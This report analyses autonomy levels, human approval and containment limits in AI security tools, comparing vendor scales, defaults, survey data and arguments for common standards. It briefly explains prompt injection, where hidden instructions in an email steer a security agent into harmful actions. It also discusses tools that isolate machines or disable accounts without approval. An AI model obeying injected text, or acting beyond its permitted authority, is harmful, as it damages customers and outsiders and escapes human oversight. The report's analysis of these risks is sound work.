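# Common standards for autonomy and human control in AI security tools

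## What AI security tools do on their own and how they can be limited

AI security tools are products that use artificial intelligence to find, investigate or stop attacks on their customers' computer systems. Some only raise alarms or give advice. Others also lock user accounts, cut computers off from the network or change code, sometimes before anyone has reviewed the case. A containment action is a step that stops an attack from spreading. If it falls on a harmless user, file or machine, it is a wrongful action, and the tool itself harms the customer.

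Organisations run that risk because they receive so many alerts and attacks move so fast. A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which these teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them. It also cites estimates of the share of alerts that were false alarms, which run from 80 to 99 per cent. That wide range suggests that the underlying studies did not all count the same thing. Attackers can encrypt hundreds or thousands of machines within minutes, according to Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025).

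### From alert to action

The US standards agency, NIST, distinguishes events from incidents in its guide to handling attacks, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). An event is any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login. An adverse event is an event with a negative consequence. An incident is more serious because it actually or imminently endangers information or a system, or breaks a law or a security policy. Much of a SOC's work is sorting the few incidents from the many other events.

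Detection software monitors networks, machines and accounts and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to let software do the first filtering because the volume is too high for people. An analyst or a tool then investigates by gathering related records, comparing the case with known false alarms and estimating how far the trouble reaches. If the case meets criteria the organisation set beforehand, the team declares an incident.

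A person or a tool must then choose a response. Shutting an attacker out at once gets a team back to normal sooner, but the team loses the chance to watch what the attacker does and learn how far the intrusion goes. Containment carries out the chosen response. Recovery restores the affected accounts and machines, which can also disrupt the business, so Nelson and colleagues want teams to weigh the disruption before they begin. None of these steps has to be done by a person. NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *RS.MI-01*, lists both automatic containment by security products and containment that staff select manually.

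A case Microsoft published about its own product shows how fast these tools can act. At QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC, a user opened a malicious file, and a legitimate Windows program then fetched more code from the attacker's server. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. By 09:25:02 the software had linked the alerts, found no sign that the attack had spread to other machines and selected the computer for isolation. Isolation began at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28. No analyst took part in these steps. The analyst who later picked up the case found the machine already off the network and a log of every action.

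That makes 128 seconds from first alert to isolation, 102 of them spent linking the alerts and selecting a response. The count leaves out the time between the opening of the file, which Microsoft's timeline puts before 09:22, and the first alert. The example also comes from a vendor showcasing its own product. Microsoft suggests that waiting for human approval could have let the attacker steal passwords and establish lasting access to the machine. This is plausible but can't be checked, because the response did not wait for approval.

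Somebody also has to set the threshold at which suspicion justifies action. Microsoft's documentation for the same feature gives a precision of 99 per cent or higher for containment actions, a figure Microsoft measures itself. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, so at 99 per cent about one action in a hundred would be a mistake. Lowering a detector's threshold would stop more attacks but also affect more innocent users.

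### Scripts and agents

Automatic containment is older than the current wave of AI. For years SOCs have used playbooks, which are scripts of the form "if this alert appears, take these steps". Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a typical one. When Microsoft's product detects a severe infection on a computer, the script isolates that computer, either immediately or after an administrator approves, depending on a setting. A plain script can therefore act without human approval, but Mohsin and colleagues point out that fixed rules often fail against attack patterns their writers did not foresee.

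An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to carry them out. Given an alert about a strange login, it might search the account's login history, find that the same address has tried two other accounts, and list the programs running on the user's laptop before proposing a response. It might take different steps in response to the same alert on another night. Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, complains in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* that people use the word "agent" both for a chatbot that suggests replies and for a system that changes live software without approval.

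Many products fall between the two. In the QNET case, machine-learning models assessed the incident and selected the response from a short menu, and a playbook carried it out. An analyst could have started the same playbook by hand.

An engineer can read a script in advance and list everything it will do, but nobody can predict an agent's full path through a case. Rules for agents therefore have to apply to what can be known in advance, namely the actions open to the agent and the points at which a person must step in. Agents also have a weakness that playbooks largely lack, called prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions in text the agent reads, such as an incoming email, and steer it into harmful actions.

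### Authority and autonomy

A tool's authority is the set of actions it is permitted to take. Its autonomy level is how independently it may take them, from giving advice only to taking actions that people review afterwards. The two are easy to confuse, but they can vary separately. A tool that can perform fifty kinds of action, but needs a person to approve every one, has wide authority and no autonomy. Another tool may have only one permitted action and complete freedom to use it.

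Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, builds on this separation in his Security Autonomy Matrix of 2026, a table in which an organisation records what it allows its AI to do. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, he gives the example of an agent that removes fraudulent emails from staff mailboxes. The agent can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message. Zeltser therefore assigns a level to each kind of action (read, write, send, spend, delete) rather than to the agent as a whole. Amazon's cloud business makes a similar distinction in its framework, which sorts AI systems by agency and by autonomy (Huang, 2025, *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*).

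An AI agent may be able to do more than its policy allows. Reavis regards a policy that confines an agent to test systems as meaningless if the agent's credentials also give it access to live systems. He wants software to block forbidden actions, with logs supplementing those blocks rather than replacing them.

Autonomy is harder to define, and several people have proposed numbered scales for it. Zeltser's has five levels: L0 (Manual), L1 (Advisory), L2 (Supervised), L3 (Conditional) and L4 (Independent). Mohsin and colleagues' scale also has five levels, and Reavis's has six. All three were inspired by J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE that sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5. The similarity is misleading, because the same number does not always mean the same degree of autonomy.

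| Level | Security Autonomy Matrix | Mohsin and colleagues | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person does all the work, without AI | Analysts do all the work by hand | AI informs and recommends; people perform every action |
| 1 | AI recommends and drafts; a person performs every action | AI ranks alerts and suggests steps; analysts decide | AI acts, but a person approves each action first |
| 2 | AI acts, but a person approves each action first | AI handles routine cases; analysts approve critical actions | A person approves a plan; AI then carries out all its steps |
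| 3 | AI acts within set limits; a person handles exceptions | AI carries out defined tasks; analysts watch and handle exceptions | AI acts within set boundaries and refers other cases to a person |
| 4 | AI acts alone; a person audits afterwards | AI runs most of the SOC; analysts audit periodically | AI acts across a broad field; people watch and intervene |

The scales differ most clearly at Level 2. On Zeltser's scale, an L2 tool takes no action until a person approves it. In Mohsin and colleagues' example of Level 2, software isolates an infected computer on its own and waits for an analyst only if the target is a critical server or a privileged account. At Reavis's Level 2, a single approval can allow dozens of actions. The Cloud Security Alliance has published another scale, for the maturity of whole security teams, where L2 means that AI assists with research but the team does not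 trust it to make good decisions.

The meaning of Level 4 also varies. Zeltser's L4 can apply to one narrow action, such as reading logs, while Mohsin and colleagues use Level 4 for a platform that hunts for threats, contains them, starts the recovery and updates its own detection models.

The names of autonomy levels are no more reliable than their numbers. Prior approval, or "human in the loop", means that a person must approve an action before it happens. Supervision, or "human on the loop", means that the tool acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. By these definitions, Zeltser's "Supervised" level is a level of prior approval. Mohsin and colleagues include "Human-in-the-Loop" in the title of their Level 3 but describe analysts who monitor the system "on the loop". Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority, because the AI can then act without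 a person approving each action. Strictly, it is a jump in autonomy, because the list of permitted actions need not change.

There is a more substantial disagreement behind the labels, about what should earn a tool more freedom. Mohsin and colleagues put their answer into a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1; λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust depends on the system's explainability, past performance and uncertainty. For a hypothetical task with complexity 0.4 and risk 0.8, and with both weights at 0.5, trust of 0.5 gives an autonomy of 0.7, which falls in their Level 3. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.94, which is Level 4, although the task's risk is unchanged. At full trust, risk has no effect on the result.

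Zeltser also lets an agent gain or lose autonomy based on its record, but he separately asks of each action how much damage a mistake could do and whether someone could undo it before the damage spreads. If the mistake couldn't be undone in time, a person must approve the action. This test seems sounder than relying on the record for rare and very damaging mistakes, since a long clean record may not include any situation where such a mistake could have happened.

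### A stolen password at 2 a.m.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a tool flags a login to an accountant's account from a country where the company has no staff. The password looks stolen. The account has opened a session on a laptop, and the laptop has started probing the domain controller, the server that every login in the company depends on. The tool could disable the account, isolate the laptop or isolate the server.

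If the accountant is only travelling, one person loses some hours of work because of the first two actions. The third could stop the whole company from logging in. Someone can reverse all three by switching the access back on, but this doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. The staff who would have to reverse the third may also need that server to log in.

At L0 the company uses no AI, and the login goes unnoticed until an analyst finds it in the records. At L1 the tool drafts a recommendation, and the person on call disables the account by hand. At L2 the tool prepares the actions and pages that person to approve them; if nobody answers, the attacker keeps access to the account. At L3 the result depends on the company's limits. Sensible limits might let the tool disable an ordinary account and isolate a laptop at once, but require it to wake someone before it acts on a server. At L4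 the tool may act on all three without waking anyone, and a person reads the log in the morning.

Suppose the company had bought a product described only as "Level 2". On Zeltser's scale, the laptop would stay connected until someone approved disconnecting it. On the scale of Mohsin and colleagues, the tool could disconnect it before anyone woke. On Reavis's scale, one approval of a plan covering all three actions would also take down the server.

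Domain controllers should not simply be off limits to security tools. Microsoft reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78 per cent of attacks that people direct by hand, and that in more than 35 per cent a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware. Disabling only the stolen account may not be enough. In an attack on a manufacturer that Microsoft describes, the attacker used a domain controller to create new administrator accounts. The security product contained two of the attacker's accounts, but the attacker came back through another that had not yet been used.

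A tool can also restrict such a server partially instead of isolating it or leaving it alone. In the manufacturer's case, the product restricted the domain controller once encryption over the network began. Microsoft intends this partial containment to block the attacker's traffic while ordinary logins continue. *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (Fenigshtein, 2025) argues that a tool can react sooner on these machines because they have less routine activity, which makes any alert more significant. The tool still needs to be more cautious there because of the disruption an outage would cause. Both articles come from the vendor, and neither establishes how often partial containment interrupts logins.

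### What a standard could fix

A common standard could leave all of these choices open and fix only the vocabulary. J3016 does this for cars by defining terms such as "Level 2", which regulators, insurers and manufacturers can then use in rules and contracts. A vocabulary for security tools would have to cover more than levels. When Microsoft's product "disables" a user, it suspends the account; when it "contains" a user, it leaves the account active but has protected computers block its use. "Confidence" needs a definition too. Microsoft's documentation gives 99 per cent or higher, as a measure of precision, while its 2025 article on ransomware gives more than 99.99 per cent without explaining how it was measured. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether the figures reflect different required levels of confidence or different methods of measurement.

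A standard could go further and require every product to include a way to demand approval before an action, a log that separates the tool's actions from those of staff, a way to undo an action, and a switch that stops the tool. The customer would still decide how to use these controls. In the 2 a.m. case, the company would have been able to require approval before the tool acted on the server, but it might not have done so.

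A standard could specify default or minimum settings. A default applies until the customer changes it. For example, a product might arrive with automatic isolation of servers switched off, and an administrator could switch it on immediately. Under a minimum, the customer could make the tool more cautious than the standard requires but never less.

The strictest option is a ban. For example, a standard might forbid any tool from isolating all of a company's login servers at once, regardless of what the customer wants or how strong the evidence is. Reavis asks whether certain combinations of power and autonomy are inadvisable, and his examples include irreversible actions. He also considers his Level 5, at which an AI sets its own goals, unsuitable for businesses today.

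Prohibitions and minimum settings are both behavioural limits, which are rules on what a tool may not do or may do only under stated conditions. A common floor is a set of these limits that every vendor's product must meet. Vocabulary and required controls do not set a common floor, because a product can satisfy both and still isolate every server in a building on its own.

### What makes a standard binding

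Standards differ in how binding they are, regardless of their content. A voluntary norm is a practice that organisations follow because they find it useful or because their peers expect it. Zeltser's matrix is a template that any company may adopt or ignore. NIST's incident guide has official standing, but private organisations use it voluntarily. Nelson and colleagues distinguish it from the standards that the US Secretary of Commerce can make binding on federal agencies.

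Manufacturers, users and other interested parties agree on a consensus standard through a formal process, usually under a standards body such as SAE. That process gives the standard authority, but its existence alone doesn't oblige anyone to comply. Certification adds proof that a product meets the standard, based on a check called a conformity assessment. The maker may do this check itself, though a certificate in the usual sense comes from an outside body. How to check claims about autonomy is still unsolved. Reavis asks what evidence would show that a system operates at its claimed level, but doesn't answer the question.

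Law binds a company whether or not it has agreed, and the state can punish a breach. Law, standards and voluntary norms can also be combined. A law may refer to a consensus standard for technical details, an insurer may require certification, and a customer can write a voluntary norm into a contract, which the vendor must then follow.

Whether a rule is binding is separate from what it requires. For example, a law could only define "Level 2", while a voluntary norm could ban an action outright. The dispute is therefore over how far industry-wide rules should limit what AI security tools may do before a person reviews the situation, and how far each vendor and customer should set their own limits.

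## The case for leaving limits to vendors and customers

People who favour discretion want each vendor to decide what its tool can do, and each customer to decide how much of that the tool may do alone. Their first argument is that the same mistake does more harm to some customers than to others. Wrongly disconnecting a salesperson's laptop wastes an afternoon, while wrongly disconnecting a hospital's records server can delay treatment. A single industry-wide level of caution would suit at most one of these customers.

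### When acting at once is cheaper

Suppose a tool has flagged a machine and can either isolate it now or wait for a person to look. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. If the machine is harmless, isolating it costs C. If the attack is real, waiting costs D. Acting at once therefore costs (1 − p)C on average, and waiting costs pD. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p)C < pD

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + D), so the tool should act at once when

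p > C/(C + D)

Customers can differ widely in how certain a tool should be before it acts. Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work, and that a delay would let an attacker do $50,000 of damage. Isolating the laptop is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 500/50,500, or about 1 per cent. The owner should want the tool to act even if 19 such alarms in 20 are false, because acting would cost $475 on average and waiting would cost $2,500.

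Suppose wrongly isolating a hospital server costs $500,000 and delaying the response to a real attack costs $200,000. Isolation then has the lower expected cost only if the probability of a real attack is above 500,000/700,000, or about 71 per cent. At 60 per cent the attack is probably real, but isolating the server would cost $200,000 on average, while waiting would cost $120,000.

Suppose a standard let tools act alone only when the probability of an attack was at least 50 per cent. The hospital could accept this minimum, since it could still require more certainty. But the laptop's owner could not choose a lower threshold, so an alarm with a 10 per cent probability would have to wait for a person, at an average cost of $5,000 instead of $450. A standard could prescribe the formula instead of a number, but somebody would still have to supply C and D, and the customer knows most about both.

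The loss from waiting, D, depends on staffing as well as on the machine. If an analyst is awake and can answer within minutes, D might fall from $50,000 to $2,000, which would raise the threshold for the same laptop to 20 per cent. A company could reasonably want one setting for office hours and another for the night.

D is also easy to get wrong. Isolating the hospital server disrupts care even when the attack is real, so D must be the damage from waiting minus the cost of that disruption. The $200,000 could be $700,000 of damage from an attack minus the $500,000 that isolation would have cost. Someone who entered the full $700,000 as D would get a threshold of 42 per cent and isolate the server too readily.

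The argument is weaker for actions that would be ruinous almost anywhere. If isolating every login server does more than 99 times as much harm as a delay, the threshold is above 99 per cent, and few customers would lose much from a rule requiring approval. The formula also assumes that the customer bears all of C. A hospital that counted its own lost revenue but not the harm to patients would set the threshold too low.

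### Room to experiment

The second argument is that products change too quickly for detailed rules. Microsoft labels several containment features as previews, including time-limited isolation of computers and actions on accounts in Amazon's cloud and the login service Okta. In 2025, *Charlotte AI*, a data sheet for CrowdStrike's AI security product, listed a tool for building custom agents as "coming soon". CrowdStrike now describes customers building agents with it.

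A new design can change the trade-offs a rule was based on. If a standard had banned security tools from acting on domain controllers when full isolation was the only option, the ban would have looked sensible, but it would also have ruled out the partial containment that Microsoft now offers. If partial containment works as Microsoft intends, it lowers C and therefore the certainty a tool needs before it acts.

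Competition is supposed to produce such designs sooner than a committee would, because vendors can try several approaches at once and customers can drop the ones that fail. Some evidence suggests that users limit agents' autonomy even when no rule requires it. *Agentic SOC explained*, a market guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes a talk at the Black Hat USA 2026 conference by engineers from a large online platform who had abandoned "unconstrained agent autonomy" for a more tightly bounded design.

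*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of 250 security staff surveyed already run AI in their SOC. According to Vectra AI, 44 per cent of these roughly 100 teams let it recommend actions that a person then carries out, 30 per cent let it take low-risk actions alone, 13 per cent also let it take medium-risk actions alone, and 13 per cent confine it to reading. A vendor of AI for SOCs commissioned the survey, and each 13 per cent group is only about 13 teams. Still, the answers also suggest that customers use their discretion, mostly with caution.

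Another argument for letting customers set limits is that they have to answer for what the tool does. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a field chief technology officer at Splunk, which sells SOC software, points out that an AI cannot explain itself to a board or reassure a regulator. The customer's security leaders have to do that, so they need to decide how much authority the tool has and where a person must step in. This is a good reason to give customers a say, but a weaker reason to leave everything to them, because the vendor builds the detector whose mistakes they have to explain.

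### How five vendors set the limits

Competition has produced products with different default behavior. Microsoft's attack disruption, the feature behind the QNET case, is on by default once the customer has the required products and settings in place, according to Appel's practitioner's guide, *Configure automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR*. CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI, by contrast, takes no automated response actions until the customer configures them. Google's customers must also opt in to its AI agents, according to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*.

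On a product page from May 2025, Darktrace offers a fully autonomous mode and a "Human Confirmation" mode, and reports that many customers start with confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks. Elastic's marketing page *What is an agentic security operations platform?* promises that a person approves every action before it happens. Elastic calls this "human on the loop", although that term usually means that a person supervises the system without approving each action first.

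| Product | Starting position | Actions that need approval | Limits the customer can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender attack disruption | Contains attacks automatically | None | Exclusions for users, groups of devices and network addresses |
| Darktrace Autonomous Response | Many customers start with confirmation | All in Human Confirmation mode; none in fully autonomous mode | Times, devices and events for which it may act |
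| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | No automated response | Those the customer selects | Which actions run alone, and under what conditions |
| Google Security Operations | AI agents off until the customer opts in | Depends on the playbook | Which verdicts and confidence scores trigger a playbook step |
| Elastic | Agents propose a response | All | None described |

Approval settings can mislead even a careful administrator. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five automation levels for a group of devices, from "Full" to "No automated response". The three in between are labeled "Semi", and the strictest of them, "require approval for all folders", requires approval for all remediation actions. Yet Microsoft's setup instructions for the same feature explain that "Semi" lets attack disruption act without manual approval. An administrator who chose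 the strictest "Semi" level could later find that the tool had isolated a computer without approval. The level that prevents this, "No automated response", also stops automated investigation of those devices.

Microsoft's general advice also differs from its own product. Its white paper *The Agentic SOC* sorts actions into three tiers. An AI agent may do low-risk work such as adding background to an alert, a person must approve medium-risk actions such as isolating an account, and people carry out high-risk steps such as declaring a breach. But attack disruption disables accounts without approval. Microsoft could defend the difference by arguing that attack disruption acts only on strong evidence, but a buyer who had read only the white paper would expect the product to require approval first.

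Google lets the playbook determine whether an action needs prior approval. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* gives the example of an alert about PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. An AI agent judges with high confidence that the threat is real, and a playbook then starts to isolate the computer. By the time an analyst opens the case, the isolation is "pending approval or completed". The same verdict can therefore result in a request for approval at one customer and immediate isolation at another. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* promises that analysts keep "absolute control" of high-impact actions. At the second customer, that would be true only in the sense that someone there had approved the playbook.

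Customers can also limit a tool by narrowing its actions. Darktrace describes a product that can block one kind of connection, hold a device to its normal behaviour or quarantine it, depending on how serious the threat looks. If file sharing looks suspicious, for example, the tool may block only the connections used for file sharing. A narrower action disrupts less when the alarm is false, so it requires less certainty.

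Reversing an action looks simple in Microsoft's product. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, staff click on the contained device to release it or on the disabled account to re-enable it. Microsoft also warns that a customer's own script for keeping employees' accounts active could accidentally restore an account that attack disruption had just disabled. Darktrace's product page and Elastic's marketing page do not explain how to undo an action, which makes the products harder to compare on a point that directly affects C.

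It matters who can change these settings because an attacker or a hurried employee might do so. Only a Security Administrator or someone in a higher role can exclude a user or device from Microsoft's automatic containment. Microsoft says a customer who wants to turn off attack disruption entirely must open a support case and give a reason. CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI can access only the data and take only the actions that its user's permissions allow.

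However, permissions can fail in practice. Vectra AI describes a vulnerability, published in August 2026, in a security product it does not name. It let someone who could write detection rules also trigger response actions without the permission those actions normally required. The vendor issued a fix, and there was no documented case of an attacker using the flaw.

This variety supports the case for discretion when customers study the settings. A cautious hospital can buy a product that waits for approval, and a small company with nobody on call at night can buy one that acts alone. But many customers may not study the settings. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 38 per cent of respondents used vendors' AI tools without customising them, while 31 per cent customised existing tools and 20 per cent built their own. The question covered AI tools in general and did not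 ask about containment settings. If customers treat those settings the same way, though, the vendor's default becomes the limit for a large share of them.

### Whether buyers can tell a good product from a bad one

Competition rewards good products only if buyers can recognise them. Otherwise vendors may win business by loosening limits or advertising impressive numbers. The published numbers are hard to compare. Microsoft's 99 per cent figure measures precision. CrowdStrike advertises accuracy of over 98 per cent for Charlotte AI, but this measures how often the software's triage decisions match those of CrowdStrike's own analysts, so a mistake they share counts as a success. The figure also covers the sorting of alerts and does not measure how often containment is wrongful.

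Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* claims that customers respond 50 per cent faster on average, but this figure does not measure how often the response is right. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google's announcement gave neither false-positive rates nor detailed criteria for when containment needs approval. Darktrace says one American municipality cut the time it took to resolve threats by 75 per cent.

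A buyer's own experience is a better guide, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose a tool takes 20 containment actions a year at one company. If 1 per cent of its actions are wrong, the company has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes that year. If 5 per cent are wrong, the chance is still 36 per cent. A year without mistakes therefore gives the company little evidence of which error rate its tool has.

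Trials offer a partial answer. AAA Washington, a motoring organisation, recounts in Darktrace's *Keep the Car Running* that it began using Darktrace's tool in confirmation mode, in which an operator had to approve each action. It wanted to see which actions the tool would recommend and how accurate they were. A trial like this produces many more judgements to check than a year of real containment, and it tests the tool on the customer's own systems, which no outside laboratory can do. Vectra AI recommends comparing a tool's verdicts with those of the customer's senior analysts, and running the same alert twice to see whether the verdict changes.

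Trials also have drawbacks. Darktrace's *To Be XOR Not to Be* describes a customer whose tool was waiting for human confirmation when an attack arrived in the early hours and succeeded. Darktrace is confident that its tool would have prevented the infection if it had been free to act, but the company chose which case to publish. A trial will probably also miss rare mistakes, and its results may no longer hold after the vendor updates its models.

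### What the SANS surveys measured

In Crowley's 2026 SANS survey of 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations, 79 per cent used AI or machine learning, but only 36 per cent had made it part of a defined workflow. Most of the other users had no agreed method of checking what the AI produced, which weakens the assumption that customers set limits deliberately.

The other survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), drew 536 responses and asked more directly about failures. Of the practitioners, 63 per cent reported significant shortcomings in how AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45 per cent in 2025. They complained mostly of false alarms, trouble recognising new kinds of threat, and confident but wrong output. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had steered their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said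 this had happened more than 20 times. The share of respondents whose organisations actively used AI for security also grew over the year, from 50 to 78 per cent. More teams therefore had the chance to see it fail, so the rise in reported shortcomings does not prove that the tools got worse.

Few teams kept the records they would need to compare products. Only 25 per cent tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17 per cent tracked its false-positive rate, the share of harmless activity it wrongly flagged. More teams, 37 per cent, tracked precision, which is the closest of these measures to the p in the formula because it shows how often an alarm is real. On that reading, more than a third of teams have some basis for setting a threshold.

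Practitioners seem aware of the problem, as 38 per cent in Bromiley's survey named the effectiveness of vendors' AI as a leading concern. Yet among organisations that assess their suppliers' AI risks, 47 per cent also trusted vendors to manage those risks without an audit, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. When asked where they were confident in AI decisions without human involvement, 37 per cent chose incident response but only 30 per cent chose confirming that a threat is real, which a tool must do correctly before it contains anything.

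Neither survey reports the facts that matter most for this dispute: how many containment actions the tools took, how many were wrongful, how much harm those mistakes did and which products made them. Being steered "in the wrong direction" could mean anything from a wasted hour to a server outage. Bromiley also works for a company that sells AI for SOCs, and his survey included only organisations that already used AI or planned to.

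### What independent tests measured

Tests of AI agents could fill some of this gap, but those Vectra AI describes mostly examined underlying models rather than the products customers buy. SecRespond, published in July 2026, tested 23 models on simulated intrusions in ten test networks. The models handled problems flagged by alerts but struggled to find intrusions that raised no alert. None fully detected and repaired the damage on any network. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, from April 2026, five models searched for attacks in 26 simulated campaigns, and the best correctly flagged an average of 3.8 per cent of the malicious activity. A security vendor wrote that benchmark but tested other companies' models.

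These are poor results for a tool that must hunt through a whole network unaided. They are less relevant to attack disruption, which acts on a narrower set of attacks after several detectors agree. They may also become outdated quickly, since a vendor can replace the model inside its product.

SIR-Bench, a third test, is more useful here because it measured false alarms. Its designers, who all work for one cloud provider, ran their own agent on 794 cases built from 129 real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1 per cent of real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4 per cent of false alarms. The designers estimated that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms.

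Those rates do not give p, which also depends on the share of alerts that are false. Suppose the agent judged 1,000 alerts, of which 900 were false. It would call about 97 of the 100 real attacks real, along with about 239 of the false alarms, so an alert it called real would have a 29 per cent chance of being an attack. If 80 per cent of the alerts were false, the chance would be 48 per cent, and if 99 per cent were false, it would be under 4 per cent. Estimates of the share of false alarms cover that whole range. In every case p is above the laptop's threshold of 1 per cent and below the hospital server's 71 per cent, so on these figures the same agent should isolate the laptop at once and wait for approval on the server.

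Vectra AI found no benchmark that compares commercial AI agents for SOCs. The three tests also did not estimate the cost of a wrongful action, so a buyer could not get C from them either. These gaps seriously weaken the claim that competition will find the best designs. They are also a problem for anyone who wants a common threshold, because a committee would have to choose one without reliable error rates, and it would know less than the hospital about the cost of an hour without its server.

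## The case for limits that bind every vendor

Supporters of common minimum limits can accept that customers know their own costs best. They argue that a tool's wrongful actions also harm people who never agreed to use it, that buyers cannot see how cautious a product is, and that a cautious vendor may lose sales to a faster one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI, made these arguments about AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They did not discuss security tools, and some of the arguments apply better than others to those tools.

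### Harm to people outside the contract

A vendor and its customer can agree in advance who pays if the tool isolates the wrong machine, but a patient whose treatment stops because of the mistake has no part in that agreement. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harm because it falls on other people. Security software can cause it on a wide scale, as it did to air passengers when a faulty CrowdStrike update stopped flights in 2024.

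This can distort a customer's settings. The hospital's threshold of 71 per cent came from weighing $500,000 for a wrongful isolation against $200,000 for a delay. Suppose the hospital bears $20,000 of the $500,000 and patients bear the rest. If it counts only its own costs, its threshold is 20,000/220,000, or about 9 per cent. At a probability of 30 per cent it would isolate the server, because isolation costs the hospital $14,000 on average and waiting costs it $60,000. For the hospital and its patients together, isolation costs $350,000 on average.

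But outsiders also suffer when a tool waits too long. If delay would let the attacker steal patients' records and cost the patients $800,000, the total cost of delay rises to $1 million and the right threshold falls to 33 per cent. A customer that ignores outsiders may therefore act too quickly or too slowly, and a rule that only adds caution corrects only the first mistake. The case for common limits is strongest for actions that mainly benefit the customer and mainly endanger others, such as accessing somebody else's computer.

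### What buyers cannot see

Because buyers have difficulty telling cautious tools from careless ones, vendors also have less reason to build cautious ones. Suppose wrongful actions by a careless tool cost a typical customer $9,000 a year, and those by a cautious tool cost $1,000. The cautious tool is worth $8,000 a year more, but a buyer who cannot tell them apart, and thinks either equally likely, expects $5,000 of damage from each and will pay the same for both. If caution costs the vendor $3,000 per customer, the vendor cannot recover that money through a higher price, even though a customer who could identify the cautious tool would pay it.

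Askell and colleagues compare the buyer to someone trying to judge the safety of aviation software. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but in the meantime they and the public would be exposed to those failures, which is worst when the damage is permanent.

Regulators also have trouble seeing inside these products. Askell and colleagues warn that a regulator who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient. That is a serious objection to a common confidence threshold, but a weaker one to a ban on particular actions, because an inspector can check whether a tool can delete backups without knowing how often its alarms are false. Publishing comparable test results might solve the buyer's problem without a ban, so that problem is at least as good a reason for disclosure as for limits.

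### A game between two vendors

Suppose two vendors, A and B, compete. Each can sell either a cautious tool, which waits for strong evidence or for a person, or a fast one, which acts on weaker evidence. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A earns 3 by being cautious and 4 by being fast, because speed wins some of B's customers. If B is fast, A earns 1 by being cautious and 2 by being fast. A does better with the fast tool whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore loosen their limits and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 3 each by staying cautious. Neither has taken customers from the other, and both are now responsible for more wrongful actions.

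Askell and colleagues set out this kind of game with letters instead of numbers and list trust among the things that help companies cooperate. With these payoffs trust does not help. If A believes that B will be cautious with probability q, caution earns A

3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

and speed earns

4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

Speed is ahead by 1 even if A is certain that B will be cautious. Something has to change the payoffs.

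Liability could make caution the better choice for vendors. If a fast vendor expects to pay L in compensation, it earns 4 − L against a cautious rival and 2 − L against a fast one, so caution earns more in both cases if L is greater than 1. At L = 1.5, for example, a vendor facing a cautious rival earns 3 by staying cautious and 2.5 by loosening its limits. However, the compensation a vendor expects to pay may be much less than the harm it does. If its wrongful actions do 10 units of harm and victims recover a twentieth of that, L is only 0.5 and both vendors still choose speed. Recovery could easily be that low for outsiders, who may not know that a security tool caused the harm.

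Publishing error rates would instead influence vendors through sales. Suppose that seeing which tool makes more mistakes leads buyers to shift V units of profit from a fast vendor to a cautious rival. The fast vendor then earns 4 − V and the cautious one 1 + V, so caution is more profitable if V is greater than 1. The published rates would have to include missed attacks, or a tool that never acted would look best. Buyers would react mainly to mistakes that hurt them, so published rates would protect hospitals more than patients.

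Repetition also helps, and Askell and colleagues caution that considering only a single round makes the problem look harder than it is. Suppose the vendors compete every year, and each stays cautious until the other loosens its limits, after which both keep their limits loose permanently. A vendor that loosens its limits first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. It has no net gain from doing so if it values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's. But this works only if each vendor can observe the other's limits. Documentation usually lists default settings but may omit a detector's threshold.

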